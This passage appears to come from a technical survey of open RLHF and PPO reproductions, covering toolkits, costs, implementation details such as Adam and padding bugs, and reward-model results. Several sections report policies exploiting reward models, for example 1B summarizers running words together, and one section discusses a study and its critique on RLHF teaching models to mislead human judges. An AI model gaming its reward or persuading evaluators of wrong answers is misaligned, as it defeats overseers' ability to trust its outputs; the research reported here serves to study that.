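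Later in 2023, Havrilla and colleagues trained models of several sizes, up to 20 billion parameters, and had human annotators compare each PPO model with the SFT model of the same size. On summarization, annotators preferred PPO more than 70% of the time at the 6B and 20B sizes. On helpfulness, with public data from Anthropic, they preferred it at least 60% of the time at every size from 160 million parameters upward. The reward model for the helpfulness task reached 72% accuracy, matching InstructGPT's. These results are some of the best evidence from 2023 that outsiders could make PPO work with public data, and they did not depend on GPT-4 as a judge.

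Havrilla and colleagues reported that large batches were critical, and they stopped runs early because longer ones overfitted heavily to the reward model. They also divided rewards by a running standard deviation, which they found significantly improved results, whereas reward scaling had made no visible difference in the Fudan tests. Their settings are slightly harder to copy because β is 0.005 in the text but 0.01 in the appendix.

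They also tried PPO without supervised fine-tuning. It worked only for the two largest models, which could already answer well enough to earn some reward. Those models kept more of their general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the original 6.9B model scored 15.1% and the model with PPO alone scored 14.9%, while the SFT model scored 2.7% and the model with SFT and PPO scored 3.0%. In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss that critics often blamed on RLHF. The Fudan group had seen the opposite when it skipped supervised fine-tuning with a model of about the same size. The trlX runs changed only eight layers, which may be why they did less damage.

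The library's other main algorithm was implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), an offline method that learns the value of each token from a fixed dataset. It came close to PPO in the human evaluations while using a small fraction of the compute, and it was less prone to exploiting the reward. Havrilla and colleagues still concluded that offline methods did not yet perform as well as PPO.

#### StableVicuna and OpenAssistant

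Stability AI announced StableVicuna in April 2023 as the first large open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. CarperAI started from Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, and fine-tuned it again on about half a million examples, many of them written by OpenAI's models. It then trained a reward model on three sets of preferences: 7,213 from OpenAssistant, 160,800 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 348,718 from SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes. If the team used these without reweighting, about two thirds of the reward model's training signal came from Reddit votes.

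CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B* model card lists a minimum length setting of 48 tokens, a kind of sampling restriction that can make the KL estimate negative. It may have done little harm here, because the software counts the prompt towards the minimum and most conversation prompts are longer than 48 tokens.

Stability AI published benchmark scores comparing StableVicuna with other open chatbots of similar size. Neither the announcement nor the model card compares it with its own SFT model, so readers can't tell whether PPO improved it. Vicuna was a strong model before any reinforcement learning, and good scores could have come entirely from the earlier stages.

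OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations and rankings from more than 13,500 people, also trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA with RLHF. Meta's license did not allow the project to distribute LLaMA-based weights directly, so it released files that users had to combine with their own copy of LLaMA. On the Vicuna test, an OpenAssistant 30B RLHF model had an Elo rating of 1068, compared with 979 for its SFT counterpart and 1110 for ChatGPT. Elo ratings come from wins and losses against a pool of opponents, and the 89-point gap between the RLHF and SFT models corresponds to the RLHF model winning about 63% of the time. That is a respectable gain for PPO, but the Vicuna test has only 80 questions, and the ratings do not correct for answer length.

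### DeepSpeed-Chat's two modes

Microsoft built its DeepSpeed-Chat toolkit to reduce running time. It promised that a single script could take a pretrained model through all three stages. The main technical addition was the Hybrid Engine, which stores and runs the policy differently for training than for generation.

For training, the engine uses ZeRO, which splits the weights, gradients and optimizer states among the GPUs. To run a layer, a GPU collects the missing pieces from the others, then discards them after use. This saves a lot of memory and adds little time to training, because each collected layer processes hundreds of tokens. During generation, the GPUs would have to repeat the exchange for every new token, so the engine switches to tensor parallelism. Each GPU then keeps a slice of every layer and exchanges only the results of its calculations, which are much smaller. The engine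 also uses faster generation routines and rearranges memory to fit more answers at once. It switches back when the rollouts are finished.

Yao and colleagues reported these times and costs on Microsoft's Azure cloud for OPT, a family of open models from Meta:

| Policy | 8 A100s (80 GB) | 64 A100s (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B | 4.1 hours, $132 | Not listed |
| 13B | 9 hours, $290 | 1.25 hours, $320 |
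| 30B | 18 hours, $580 | 4 hours, $1,024 |
| 66B | 2.1 days, $1,620 | 7.5 hours, $1,920 |
| 175B | Not listed | 20 hours, $5,120 |

All of these work out at about $4 per GPU-hour. According to a footnote headed "Very Important Details", they cover only the PPO stage, for one pass over 135 million tokens, half in prompts and half in generated answers. The footnote also describes this as 131,900 prompts and 131,900 answers of 256 tokens each, which comes to only 67.5 million tokens, so one of these counts must be wrong by a factor of two. Havrilla and colleagues used 131,900 when they compared speeds. A run of that size is about half as long as InstructGPT's and more than three times as long as the AlpacaFarm run at its best point.

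The other stages add relatively little. For a 13B policy on eight 40 GB A100s, supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, the reward model 15 minutes and PPO 10.8 hours. The reward model trained quickly because it had only 350 million parameters. Its size also saves a great deal of memory, because the value model is equally small. With a 7B policy, the total in the earlier arithmetic would drop from 252 GB to about 132 GB, barely more than DPO needs. But small reward models are easier to exploit, as Bai and colleagues had found, so the default recipe saved time and memory by weakening the part of RLHF whose quality mattered most.

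Yao and colleagues reported that DeepSpeed-Chat was up to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI, another open toolkit, and up to 10.5 times as fast as a standard Hugging Face setup. Havrilla and colleagues found a small advantage over trlX. With a 6.7B model, DeepSpeed-Chat processed 0.44 samples per second per GPU and trlX processed 0.41.

The DeepSpeed-Chat paper shows a short sample conversation but does not report a win rate against the SFT model. Santacroce and colleagues made a similar comparison using a modified copy of the DeepSpeed-Chat code. They ran LoRA-based PPO on the toolkit's default datasets, with a reward model as large as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge. With LLaMA 7B, the two were about even, with PPO winning 42.2% of comparisons and the SFT model 41.7%. With OPT 1.3B, PPO won by 54.8% to 31.8%. So the pipeline could improve a weak model, but PPO on its default data added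 little to a stronger one.

### PPO on two GPUs

In September 2023, Sun and colleagues cut the hardware for AlpacaFarm's PPO stage from eight A100s to two. They reused the SFT and reward models that Dubois and colleagues had released, and trained LoRA matrices of rank 8 in the attention layers of the policy and the value model. These matrices had 16.7 million parameters in total, about 0.2% of LLaMA 7B. The policy and value model were on one GPU, and the two frozen models were on the other.

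They ran each configuration three times and used AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators to measure win rates against Davinci003:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm's SFT model | 37.0% |
| AlpacaFarm's released PPO model, full fine-tuning | 46.7% |
| LoRA, same KL penalty | 47.5% |
| LoRA, no KL penalty | 48.2% |
| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% |

The Jensen–Shannon penalty measures how far the policy and the reference model each are from the average of the two. In the row marked "same KL penalty", a negative KL estimate for a token counts as zero, as in AlpacaFarm's code. This removes the unearned reward from negative estimates, which had disrupted some StackLLaMA runs.

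LoRA's lead of 0.8 points over the released model is smaller than the sampling error from 805 test instructions, so the safe reading is that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. The LoRA model was also trained on more rollouts, about 25,600 when Sun and colleagues reported results, compared with about 10,000 for the released model. Their run took 10 hours on two GPUs, or 20 GPU-hours, compared with under 16 for the best run that Dubois and colleagues described. LoRA let people who could not get eight GPUs at the same time run PPO, though it did not reduce the GPU-hours needed.

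LoRA multiplies its added matrices by a scaling factor, which Sun and colleagues set to 64. With the LoRA software's default of 1, the win rate was about 6 points lower, a loss of more than half the gain from PPO.

#### Why the KL penalty seemed unnecessary

PPO-max had needed the KL penalty to prevent collapse, but removing it here did no harm. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself restrains the policy, because most of the original weights cannot change. In the trlX experiments, freezing layers also kept the policy closer to its starting point, and in some cases Havrilla and colleagues could drop the penalty.

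However, LoRA only loosely limits how far training moves the policy, because a low-rank change can still be large. By step 180, the KL without a penalty was six times as high as with the standard penalty. Across the experiments, win rates rose with the KL at first and then fell, with the best results at about 0.05 to 0.12 per token. Stopping at around 100 steps therefore partly substituted for the penalty. The Fudan group ran PPO-max for 10,000 steps, which gives a policy far more time to exploit errors in the reward model.

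The judges may also have missed some of the damage. Simulated annotators tend to favor long answers, and removing the penalty made answers longer. When Sun and colleagues asked for biographies, the model with the penalty wrote 171 tokens on average and the one without it wrote 218. They checked the facts in these biographies separately:

| Model | Facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
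| SFT model | 19.3 | 39.7% |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 37.1 | 34.5% |
| PPO, LoRA with KL penalty | 26.7 | 39.4% |
| PPO, LoRA without penalty | 33.9 | 38.4% |

The fully fine-tuned PPO model made about 24 false statements per biography, twice as many as the SFT model. LoRA kept the share of correct facts nearly unchanged, with or without the penalty, although longer answers still contained more errors in total.

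Full fine-tuning without the penalty on the same data would decide the matter. Sun and colleagues said so, but they did not have the GPUs to run that experiment. Their result supports dropping the penalty in short LoRA runs. It does not contradict the Fudan finding, which concerned long runs in which every weight could change.

### One base model in four roles

With LoRA, the four models in PPO are mostly duplicates. StackLLaMA had already let the policy and the reference model share one 8-bit base. Santacroce and colleagues did the same for the value and reward models. If the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, switching off its LoRA matrices recovers the reward model, so only two full models need to be in memory.

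Their method, Hydra-RLHF, merges these two as well. It is unrelated to the layer sharing in trlX, despite the name. First, it trains one model with two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a reward score. The loss adds the two tasks together:

loss = next-token loss on the preferred answer + 0.1 × reward-model loss on the pair

PPO then adds two sets of LoRA matrices to this base, one for the policy and one for the value model. When both sets are turned off, the base acts as the reference model with one output layer and as the reward model with the other. A variant called Joined Hydra uses a single set of matrices for both the policy and the value model.

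| Setup | Full models in memory | Batch size per GPU | Memory per GPU | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 1 | 68 GB | 18.8 |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 71 GB | 6.5 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 68 GB | 5.0 |

Hydra-PPO used as much memory as LoRA-PPO because the team used the memory it saved to run larger batches. The larger batches cut the time per sample by 65%, and almost all of that reduction came in inference.

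Joined Hydra, which uses one set of LoRA matrices for both the policy and the value model, was the fastest, but it was highly unstable, and finding workable settings took several attempts. On Stack Exchange questions, GPT-4 preferred the SFT model to Joined Hydra by 52% to 35%, but it preferred Hydra-PPO, which uses separate sets, to the SFT model by 49% to 42%. StackLLaMA also shared one set of matrices, and it used the same 7B base model and the same kind of data. Sharing the matrices probably did StackLLaMA more harm than good, although Joined Hydra differs from it in other respects.

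Ordinary LoRA-PPO also lost to the SFT model on Stack Exchange, 42% to 46%. Its answers became repetitive, and repeated attempts did not fix this. That run used both LoRA and a KL penalty, so combining them does not guarantee that a policy won't exploit its reward model. On summarization, with OpenAI's comparison data, the same method beat the SFT model 45% to 32%. PPO did best where the preference data was best, which suggests that memory was not the only thing that limited the other runs.

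Hydra-PPO's average win rate with LLaMA 7B was also higher than LoRA-PPO's, at 55.5% against 50.7%. Santacroce and colleagues thought this might be because Hydra-PPO had a better reward model. With OPT 1.3B, LoRA-PPO had the higher win rate, perhaps because a small model has less capacity for two tasks.

### The price of a run and the price of a result

The $132 figure for a 6.7B model covers one PPO run by someone who already knows the right settings, and few outsiders knew them. Havrilla and colleagues described reinforcement learning as "notoriously brittle to hyperparameter choice", and trlX came with tools for automatic sweeps. Trying three learning rates, three values of β and two batch sizes takes 18 runs, or about $2,400 at DeepSpeed-Chat's prices. The LoRA results that Sun and colleagues report took 21 runs, not counting any they didn't report. At 20 GPU-hours per run and $4 per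 GPU-hour, those 21 runs cost about $1,700, compared with $80 for a single run.

Sweeping hyperparameters on a toy problem takes less compute. Weights & Biases' *RLHF Hyperparameter Optimization for trlX* tunes PPO to write positive movie reviews. But good settings for that task may be wrong for a chatbot with a different reward model, since even AlpacaFarm's simulated and human labels needed values of β that differed by a factor of ten.

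To choose the best run, Santacroce and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward, excluding runs that had obviously diverged. This costs nothing, but it favors policies that exploit the reward model in less obvious ways. At AlpacaFarm's price of $242 per model, having people judge all 18 runs in the example would cost about $4,400, more than the computing. Runs that finish with a high reward but turn out, after evaluation, to be no better than the SFT model cost more than runs that crash early.

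Toolkits and LoRA reduced the memory and compute each attempt needed, but they did not reduce the number of attempts. Better knowledge of the implementation could reduce that number. When Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's summarization results in 2024, it used one learning rate for every stage and ran no sweeps.

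## Reproducing OpenAI's code: implementation details from 2023 and 2024

A working PPO program depends on dozens of small choices that papers rarely mention. OpenAI had made these choices in *lm-human-preferences*, its 2019 code. In October 2023, Hugging Face published a write-up by Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, who had rebuilt that code in PyTorch and listed the choices they found in it. Their program produced nearly the same learning curves as OpenAI's on two tasks, but they could not get a third, summarization, to work. A second team that included Huang succeeded with a newer version of the summarization task in March 2024, and Hugging Face later built TRL's PPO trainer on that work.

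### Matching the learning curves

In the two tasks that worked, the model reads up to 64 tokens of a book passage and writes the next 24. The reward model gives higher scores to positive sentiment in one task and to physical description in the other. Both tasks are useful for testing code because they are much easier than being a good chatbot. A correct program should succeed every time, so a gap between the two curves probably comes from the code.

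Even running OpenAI's original code was difficult. Some of OpenAI's data was missing or corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets. The old version of TensorFlow didn't work on A100 GPUs, and the program ran out of memory on eight V100s with 16 GB each. It ran only on eight V100s with 32 GB each, which Amazon was the only cloud provider to offer. The code had been public for four years, but few outsiders could have run it to check their own programs.

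Matching curves are strong evidence that two programs do the same thing. They track only training metrics, so they provide little evidence about whether people would prefer the results.

### Mistakes that distort probabilities

PPO repeatedly compares the updated policy's probabilities with those of the policy that generated the rollout, and the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. Several details on the list keep these comparisons valid, and getting them wrong doesn't necessarily crash the program.

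One of these details is padding. A program processes many prompts together and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. GPT-2 also receives a number for each token's position, and the padding should not count. If a one-token prompt is followed by two padding tokens and a three-token answer, OpenAI's code numbers the six positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the answer starts at position 1, as it would without padding. A program that counted from 0 to 5 would start the answer at position 3, and the answer's probability would then depend on how much padding its prompt needed.

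Hugging Face's transformers library makes this easy to get wrong. Its text-generation function corrects the positions automatically, but a program that runs the model directly, as in training, has to supply the correct positions itself. When the team also supplied them during generation, the output collapsed.

Temperature can cause a similar mismatch. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the sampler divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the sampler picks the first one 81% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. If the training code omits the division, it calculates a probability of 73% and updates a different policy from the one that generated the answer. In an informal test without the division, Hugging Face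 saw the KL rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate. The generation settings that gave StackLLaMA negative KL estimates also made the sampled distribution differ from the calculated one.

Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, randomly switches off parts of a network on each pass. With dropout on, an unchanged policy might give a token a probability of 0.50 when it generates the answer and 0.40 when PPO recomputes it. The ratio ρ should be exactly 1 before the first update, but here it is 0.8, already at the clipping limit. OpenAI's code therefore turns dropout off while training the policy.

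The ratio is an easy test for mistakes of this kind. Hugging Face advises users in its *PPO Trainer* documentation to check that the average ratio stays around 1.0, and to investigate if it reaches 2 or falls to 0.1. This check would catch dropout, but it would miss a forgotten temperature if the program fails to divide by it both times it calculates the probability, because the two errors cancel in the ratio.

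### Keeping rewards on a known scale

OpenAI's code normalizes the reward model's scores once before training the reward model and again afterwards, using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the original language model's answers. This affects the penalty for badly ended answers. The 2019 code cuts each answer off at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, to give labelers something close to a complete sentence. An answer with no full stop in that range gets a score of −1, whatever the reward model would have given it. On the normalized scale, this is a moderate penalty, one standard deviation below the original model's average. If someone copied this rule but skipped the normalization, and the raw scores averaged −4, a score of −1 would be a large bonus and the policy would learn to avoid full stops.

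OpenAI's code also "whitens" rewards and advantages within each minibatch, dividing them by their standard deviation and, for advantages, also subtracting the mean. Whitening made AlpacaFarm's training unstable when minibatches were small, but the reproduction did not have this problem because it used a single minibatch for each batch of rollouts. TensorFlow and PyTorch also calculate the variance differently by default. For nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, TensorFlow gives 0.067 and PyTorch gives 0.075. The difference is negligible over the thousands of tokens in an ordinary batch, but it matters for matching numbers exactly.

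Papers do not always match the code. The final layer of OpenAI's reward model starts with random weights whose standard deviation is 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width of the model. The 2020 summarization paper omits the square root, so a reader who followed it for GPT-2 large, which has a width of 1,280, would start with weights about 36 times too small. The write-up's own worked example of the KL penalty adds β times the log-ratio to the reward when it should subtract it, so a program written from that example would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

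### Why the same Adam settings gave different updates

The most surprising entry on the list concerns the Adam optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It changes the weight by roughly α·m/√v, where α is the learning rate, and adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Both averages are too small at first because they start at zero, so Adam corrects them by an amount that depends on the step number t.

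PyTorch and TensorFlow make this correction in a different order. Their formulas can be written the same way except for one term, c:

change at step t = α × [√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] × mₜ / (√vₜ + c)

- In PyTorch, c = ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ).
- In TensorFlow, c = ε.

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages change and are unrelated to the KL coefficient β. With β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the square root at step 1 is √0.001, or 0.032. PyTorch's term is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while TensorFlow's is 10⁻⁵, about 32 times as large. The gap closes slowly, with PyTorch's term reaching about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at step 100 and 8 × 10⁻⁶ at step 1,000.

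A small c hardly matters for a weight with a large gradient, but it matters a great deal for one with a tiny gradient. At step 1, the formulas reduce to g / (|g| + 0.00001) in PyTorch and g / (|g| + 0.00032) in TensorFlow, where g is the gradient and the result is a fraction of the learning rate:

| Gradient | PyTorch's first change | TensorFlow's first change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
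| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.000001 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

Early in training, TensorFlow's version of Adam barely changes weights with tiny gradients, while PyTorch's makes large updates to them. Large updates are most harmful to PPO at this stage, because the value model's output layer starts at zero and its early predictions are poor.

To measure the effect, the team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and fed them to its own program. It trained with PyTorch's Adam and with a version it had rewritten to follow TensorFlow's formula, then compared the policies after the first two epochs.

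| Measurement | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the earlier policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far as in the original, measured by KL, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many ratios. The rewritten optimizer brought every number back close to the original, which is good evidence that the optimizer caused the difference.

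With the smallest GPT-2, final performance was about the same with either version of Adam. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the KL and in the reward model's scores. In one sentiment run the KL reached 17.5, although the adaptive penalty's target was 6. Hugging Face did not establish why the larger model was affected more. It may be because its gradients are spread over more weights and are individually smaller.

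The open projects of 2023 mostly used PyTorch, and many trained models several times the size of GPT-2 XL. A group that copied OpenAI's learning rate and ε would have got larger early updates than OpenAI did, and keeping PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸ would have made them larger still. This probably contributed to some unstable runs, but it can't explain PPO's failures in general, because a lower learning rate also makes the updates smaller. The 2024 summarization study listed ε = 10⁻⁵ for a PyTorch optimizer and still trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

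### A $3,000 run that still failed

The 2023 team left summarization out of its reproduction because training was slow and brittle. One run kept the GPUs only about 30% busy and took almost four days. At $31.212 an hour for the machine, the run cost about $3,000, even though the model was far smaller than LLaMA 7B.

The reward went up during the run, but the summaries were poor. Ziegler and colleagues had described their summarization models as "smart copiers", which mostly copied suitable sentences from the source text. The reproduction did not learn to do this. The team wrote that the policy had clearly overfitted "somehow" but did not identify the cause.

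So even a program that matched OpenAI's curves on two tasks could fail on a harder one. The checks on the easy tasks had not ruled out every bug, and the replacement datasets may also have contributed. Each attempt cost $3,000, so testing the possible causes one by one was impractical.

### A better summarization task

The follow-up, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, came out in March 2024 from researchers at Hugging Face, the Université de Montréal's Mila institute and the games company NetEase. They reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work rather than its 2019 work. The task was to summarize a Reddit post in a sentence or two, like the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries Reddit users write themselves.

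The researchers chose summarization because it is much easier to study than open-ended chat. Training on short answers is fast, so the team could repeat experiments often, and a bad summary usually has visible faults, such as an invented fact or a missing main point. OpenAI had also published its human comparisons for this task. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models, on machines with eight H100 GPUs. They ran every stage with four random seeds and published both the failures and the successes.

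Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a separate learning rate for each stage. The 2024 team used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO at all three model sizes. It took most of its other settings from OpenAI, including a β of 0.05, a λ of 0.95 and a million rollouts. Because OpenAI had already done most of the searching, the result is weaker evidence that PPO needs little tuning, but it does show that PPO can work without a new search for every model.

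The paper lists 25 details, many of them about preparing data. For example, if a post is too long, the program removes whole paragraphs from the end. The prompt must end with "TL;DR:" and no trailing space, because a trailing space changes how the text is tokenized and can produce odd output. The team compared PPO runs with and without only one of the details, reward whitening, so the study shows that the full recipe works but not which of the other steps are necessary.

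### Teaching a model to stop

Several of the details concern the end-of-text token. Programmers often also use it for padding, as Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends for generation. But supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it then also ignores the real end of every example, and the model never learns to stop. Its answers run to the length limit, which adds to RLHF's tendency to make answers longer. The 2024 study used a separate padding token, and its models learned to end their summaries.

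The reward is also invalid when a summary lacks an end-of-text token. The reward model calculates a number at every token, but training adjusts only the one at the end-of-text token, so only that number has a defined meaning. In one example from the 1B models, the numbers along a finished summary went from −4.87 at the first word to −1.83 near the end, then 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. If the program cut the same summary off two tokens earlier and used the last number available, the summary would score −1.83 instead of 0.65 for reasons unrelated to its quality.

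The team solved this with what it calls the "EOS trick" (EOS stands for "end of sequence"). The policy always generates 53 tokens, and the program discards everything after the first end-of-text token. If there is none, the answer gets a fixed score of −1. This gives every score a defined meaning and discourages answers that don't finish within 53 tokens.

The fixed score of −1 for a summary without an ending has the same weakness here as in the 2019 code. The 2024 team shifted its scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but its SFT models did worse than people. In two published examples, the largest reward model gave summaries from the 1B SFT model −3.4 and −4.0, so a summary without an ending would have scored higher. The study reports no run in which the model exploited this, perhaps because its SFT models had already learned to end their summaries. The PPO trainer that Hugging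 Face now maintains in TRL subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score, so a missing ending always lowers the score. However, the reward model's score is undefined for a summary without an ending.

### Results by model size

Larger reward models agreed better with people, and the gap was much wider when the team compared them with GPT-3.5:

| Reward model | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
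|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

Accuracy varied widely between batches of human labels. The 1B model was right 50.8% of the time on one batch, which is about chance, and 77.1% on another. The test data is deliberately hard. It includes comparisons between summaries from 241 pairs of sources, such as models and human writers, while the training data covers only 47 pairs. The reward models did almost as well on news summaries, which were not in their training data.

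PPO then improved the summaries, and the improvement grew with model size. GPT-3.5, the judge, chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Both the 2.8B and 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. PPO's summaries were also longer than the SFT models', but PPO still did better when the team compared summaries of similar length. Because these results depend on an AI judge, they are weaker evidence than the human comparisons in AlpacaFarm and the trlX paper.

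Two of the four 1B runs over-optimized. Their policies ended at a KL of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, in strings that began like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With a β of 0.05, the KL penalty took about 2.5 and 4.3 points off their rewards, but they still ended with a higher total reward than the other two runs. Choosing the run with the best training objective would therefore have meant choosing one of the over-optimized runs. All four runs used the same code and settings, so chance alone decided which failed.

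The reward model is the most likely weak point, since the 1B reward model disagreed with GPT-3.5 more than half the time. Its accuracy on human labels was only four points below that of the 2.8B model, so accuracy alone would not have revealed much of a difference. A 1B policy can still succeed, as Hugging Face found when it later tested TRL's PPO trainer with a 1B SFT model and reward model from this study. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's.

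#### Why whitening shortened the summaries

Whitening the rewards made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate. When the team compared summaries of equal length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so whitening seems to have changed length more than quality. The paper gives no reason, but the formula suggests one. OpenAI's version divides the rewards by their standard deviation around the mean and leaves the mean where it was:

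new reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation + mean

Consider 50-token summaries that each receive a score of 3 at the last token and, ignoring the KL penalty, nothing before it. The mean reward per token is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.42. Rescaling turns the last token's reward into 7.06 and each of the zeros into −0.083. This changes the policy's objective by penalizing length. Ten more tokens lose 0.83 points, equivalent to 0.35 points of the original score. If the average score were negative, the zeros would become positive and the same formula would reward longer answers.

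#### A comparison with DPO's implied scores

The team also trained DPO models on the same preference pairs in the same order. A DPO policy implies a score for each answer, which is β times the log of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the SFT model. These scores predicted human choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. DPO may be harder to learn because it has to change the probabilities of many tokens, while a reward model can change its score by adjusting one output. But the team used the reward model's learning rate and batch size for DPO, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

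### The details that became standard

OpenRLHF, a toolkit first released in August 2023, shows which of these lessons lasted. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) listed the techniques the toolkit uses to stabilize PPO, most of which had appeared in earlier work.

| Technique in OpenRLHF | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Score only at the end-of-text token | The 2024 summarization study |
| Reward normalization | OpenAI's 2019 code, PPO-max |
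| Advantage normalization over the whole batch, across all GPUs | AlpacaFarm |
| Value model that starts from the reward model | InstructGPT, AlpacaFarm, the 2024 summarization study |
| Frozen policy while the value model learns | PPO-max |
| Extra loss on pretraining text | InstructGPT, PPO-max |
| Lower learning rate for the policy than for the value model | PPO-max |

OpenAI's 2019 code normalized advantages within each minibatch, but OpenRLHF does not. OpenRLHF also sets its value model's learning rate 18 times as high as its policy's (9 × 10⁻⁶ against 5 × 10⁻⁷), while the 2024 summarization study used a single rate for everything. Both approaches to learning rates worked, so neither can be essential.

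Hu and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 7B with these settings, and the reward rose steadily while the KL stayed stable. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to the SFT model on 63.5% of 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. This is a clear gain on general instructions, a broader task than summarization. The PPO model's answers were probably also longer than the SFT model's, since they averaged 2,165 characters, compared with 1,934 for a DPO model trained on the same preference data.

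PPO was still the default algorithm in OpenRLHF in autumn 2026, and the example PPO command turns on reward normalization. Users can also set a fixed reward, such as −0.5, for answers that reach the length limit, much like the −1 in OpenAI's 2019 code. A newer kind of probability mismatch can arise because OpenRLHF generates answers with vLLM, a separate program built for speed, whose probabilities may differ slightly from the training program's even with identical weights. Users can choose to correct for the difference or leave out tokens where it is too large.

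Hugging Face rebuilt TRL's PPO trainer around the 2024 study, but its *TRL v1.0* (2026) does not include PPO among the library's stable methods. The trainer is now in an experimental module, whose interface can change without notice.

### A bug fix that reversed a published result

Implementation errors can also distort what researchers conclude about RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that PPO made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Other researchers often cited the paper as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

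Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work and began by rerunning its code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the task they examined, the model reads a long story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. As in the published results, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT model that came with the original code already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

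The cause was the data preparation, which cut every story off after about 482 tokens, although LLaMA 2 can process 4,096. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, PPO could only make the arguments more persuasive.

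Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required a longer context window, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. To separate the effect of the full story from these other changes, they ran the new model and prompts with the old shortened stories too.

| Setup | Accuracy during PPO |
|---|---|
| Original paper: LLaMA 2, shortened story | From about 52% to about 50% |
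| Llama 3.1, new prompts, shortened story | Stayed close to chance |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, full story | From 49% to 72% |

With the full story, PPO taught the model to answer correctly, the opposite of the published result. Comparing the last two rows shows that access to the story produced most of the gain. Chandna and colleagues went further and concluded that the missing text was entirely responsible for reward rising at the expense of accuracy. But accuracy had already stopped falling in the middle row, where the text was still missing, so the new model or the new prompts must have had some effect. The researchers did not test those two changes separately.

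Their check also covered only one of the paper's three experimental setups and did not repeat the tests with people. Each run needed eight A100s for about three days, and they could do only one at a time. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the paper's programming task, but did not retrain a model to see whether this mattered.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate human judges who have no time to read a long text. They also pointed out that truncation is common in toolkits such as trlX. Withholding the story is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but their paper had not described the choice and had presented its training as standard practice.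 If truncation is common in those toolkits, that is a reason to worry about other results produced with them.

Both explanations fit the reward curve. A rising reward with falling accuracy looks exactly like reward over-optimization, and a team that saw it in 2023 would probably have blamed PPO or the reward model. Chandna and colleagues found the real problem by looking at the answers and asking why nearly all of them were the same letter.

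## Flaws in the open reward models

Correct code doesn't help if the reward model gives high scores to bad answers. Most open projects checked their reward models on held-out preference pairs, where accuracy was usually between 60% and 75%. This measures how well a model ranks answers like those in its training data, but during PPO the policy starts to write different answers and moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

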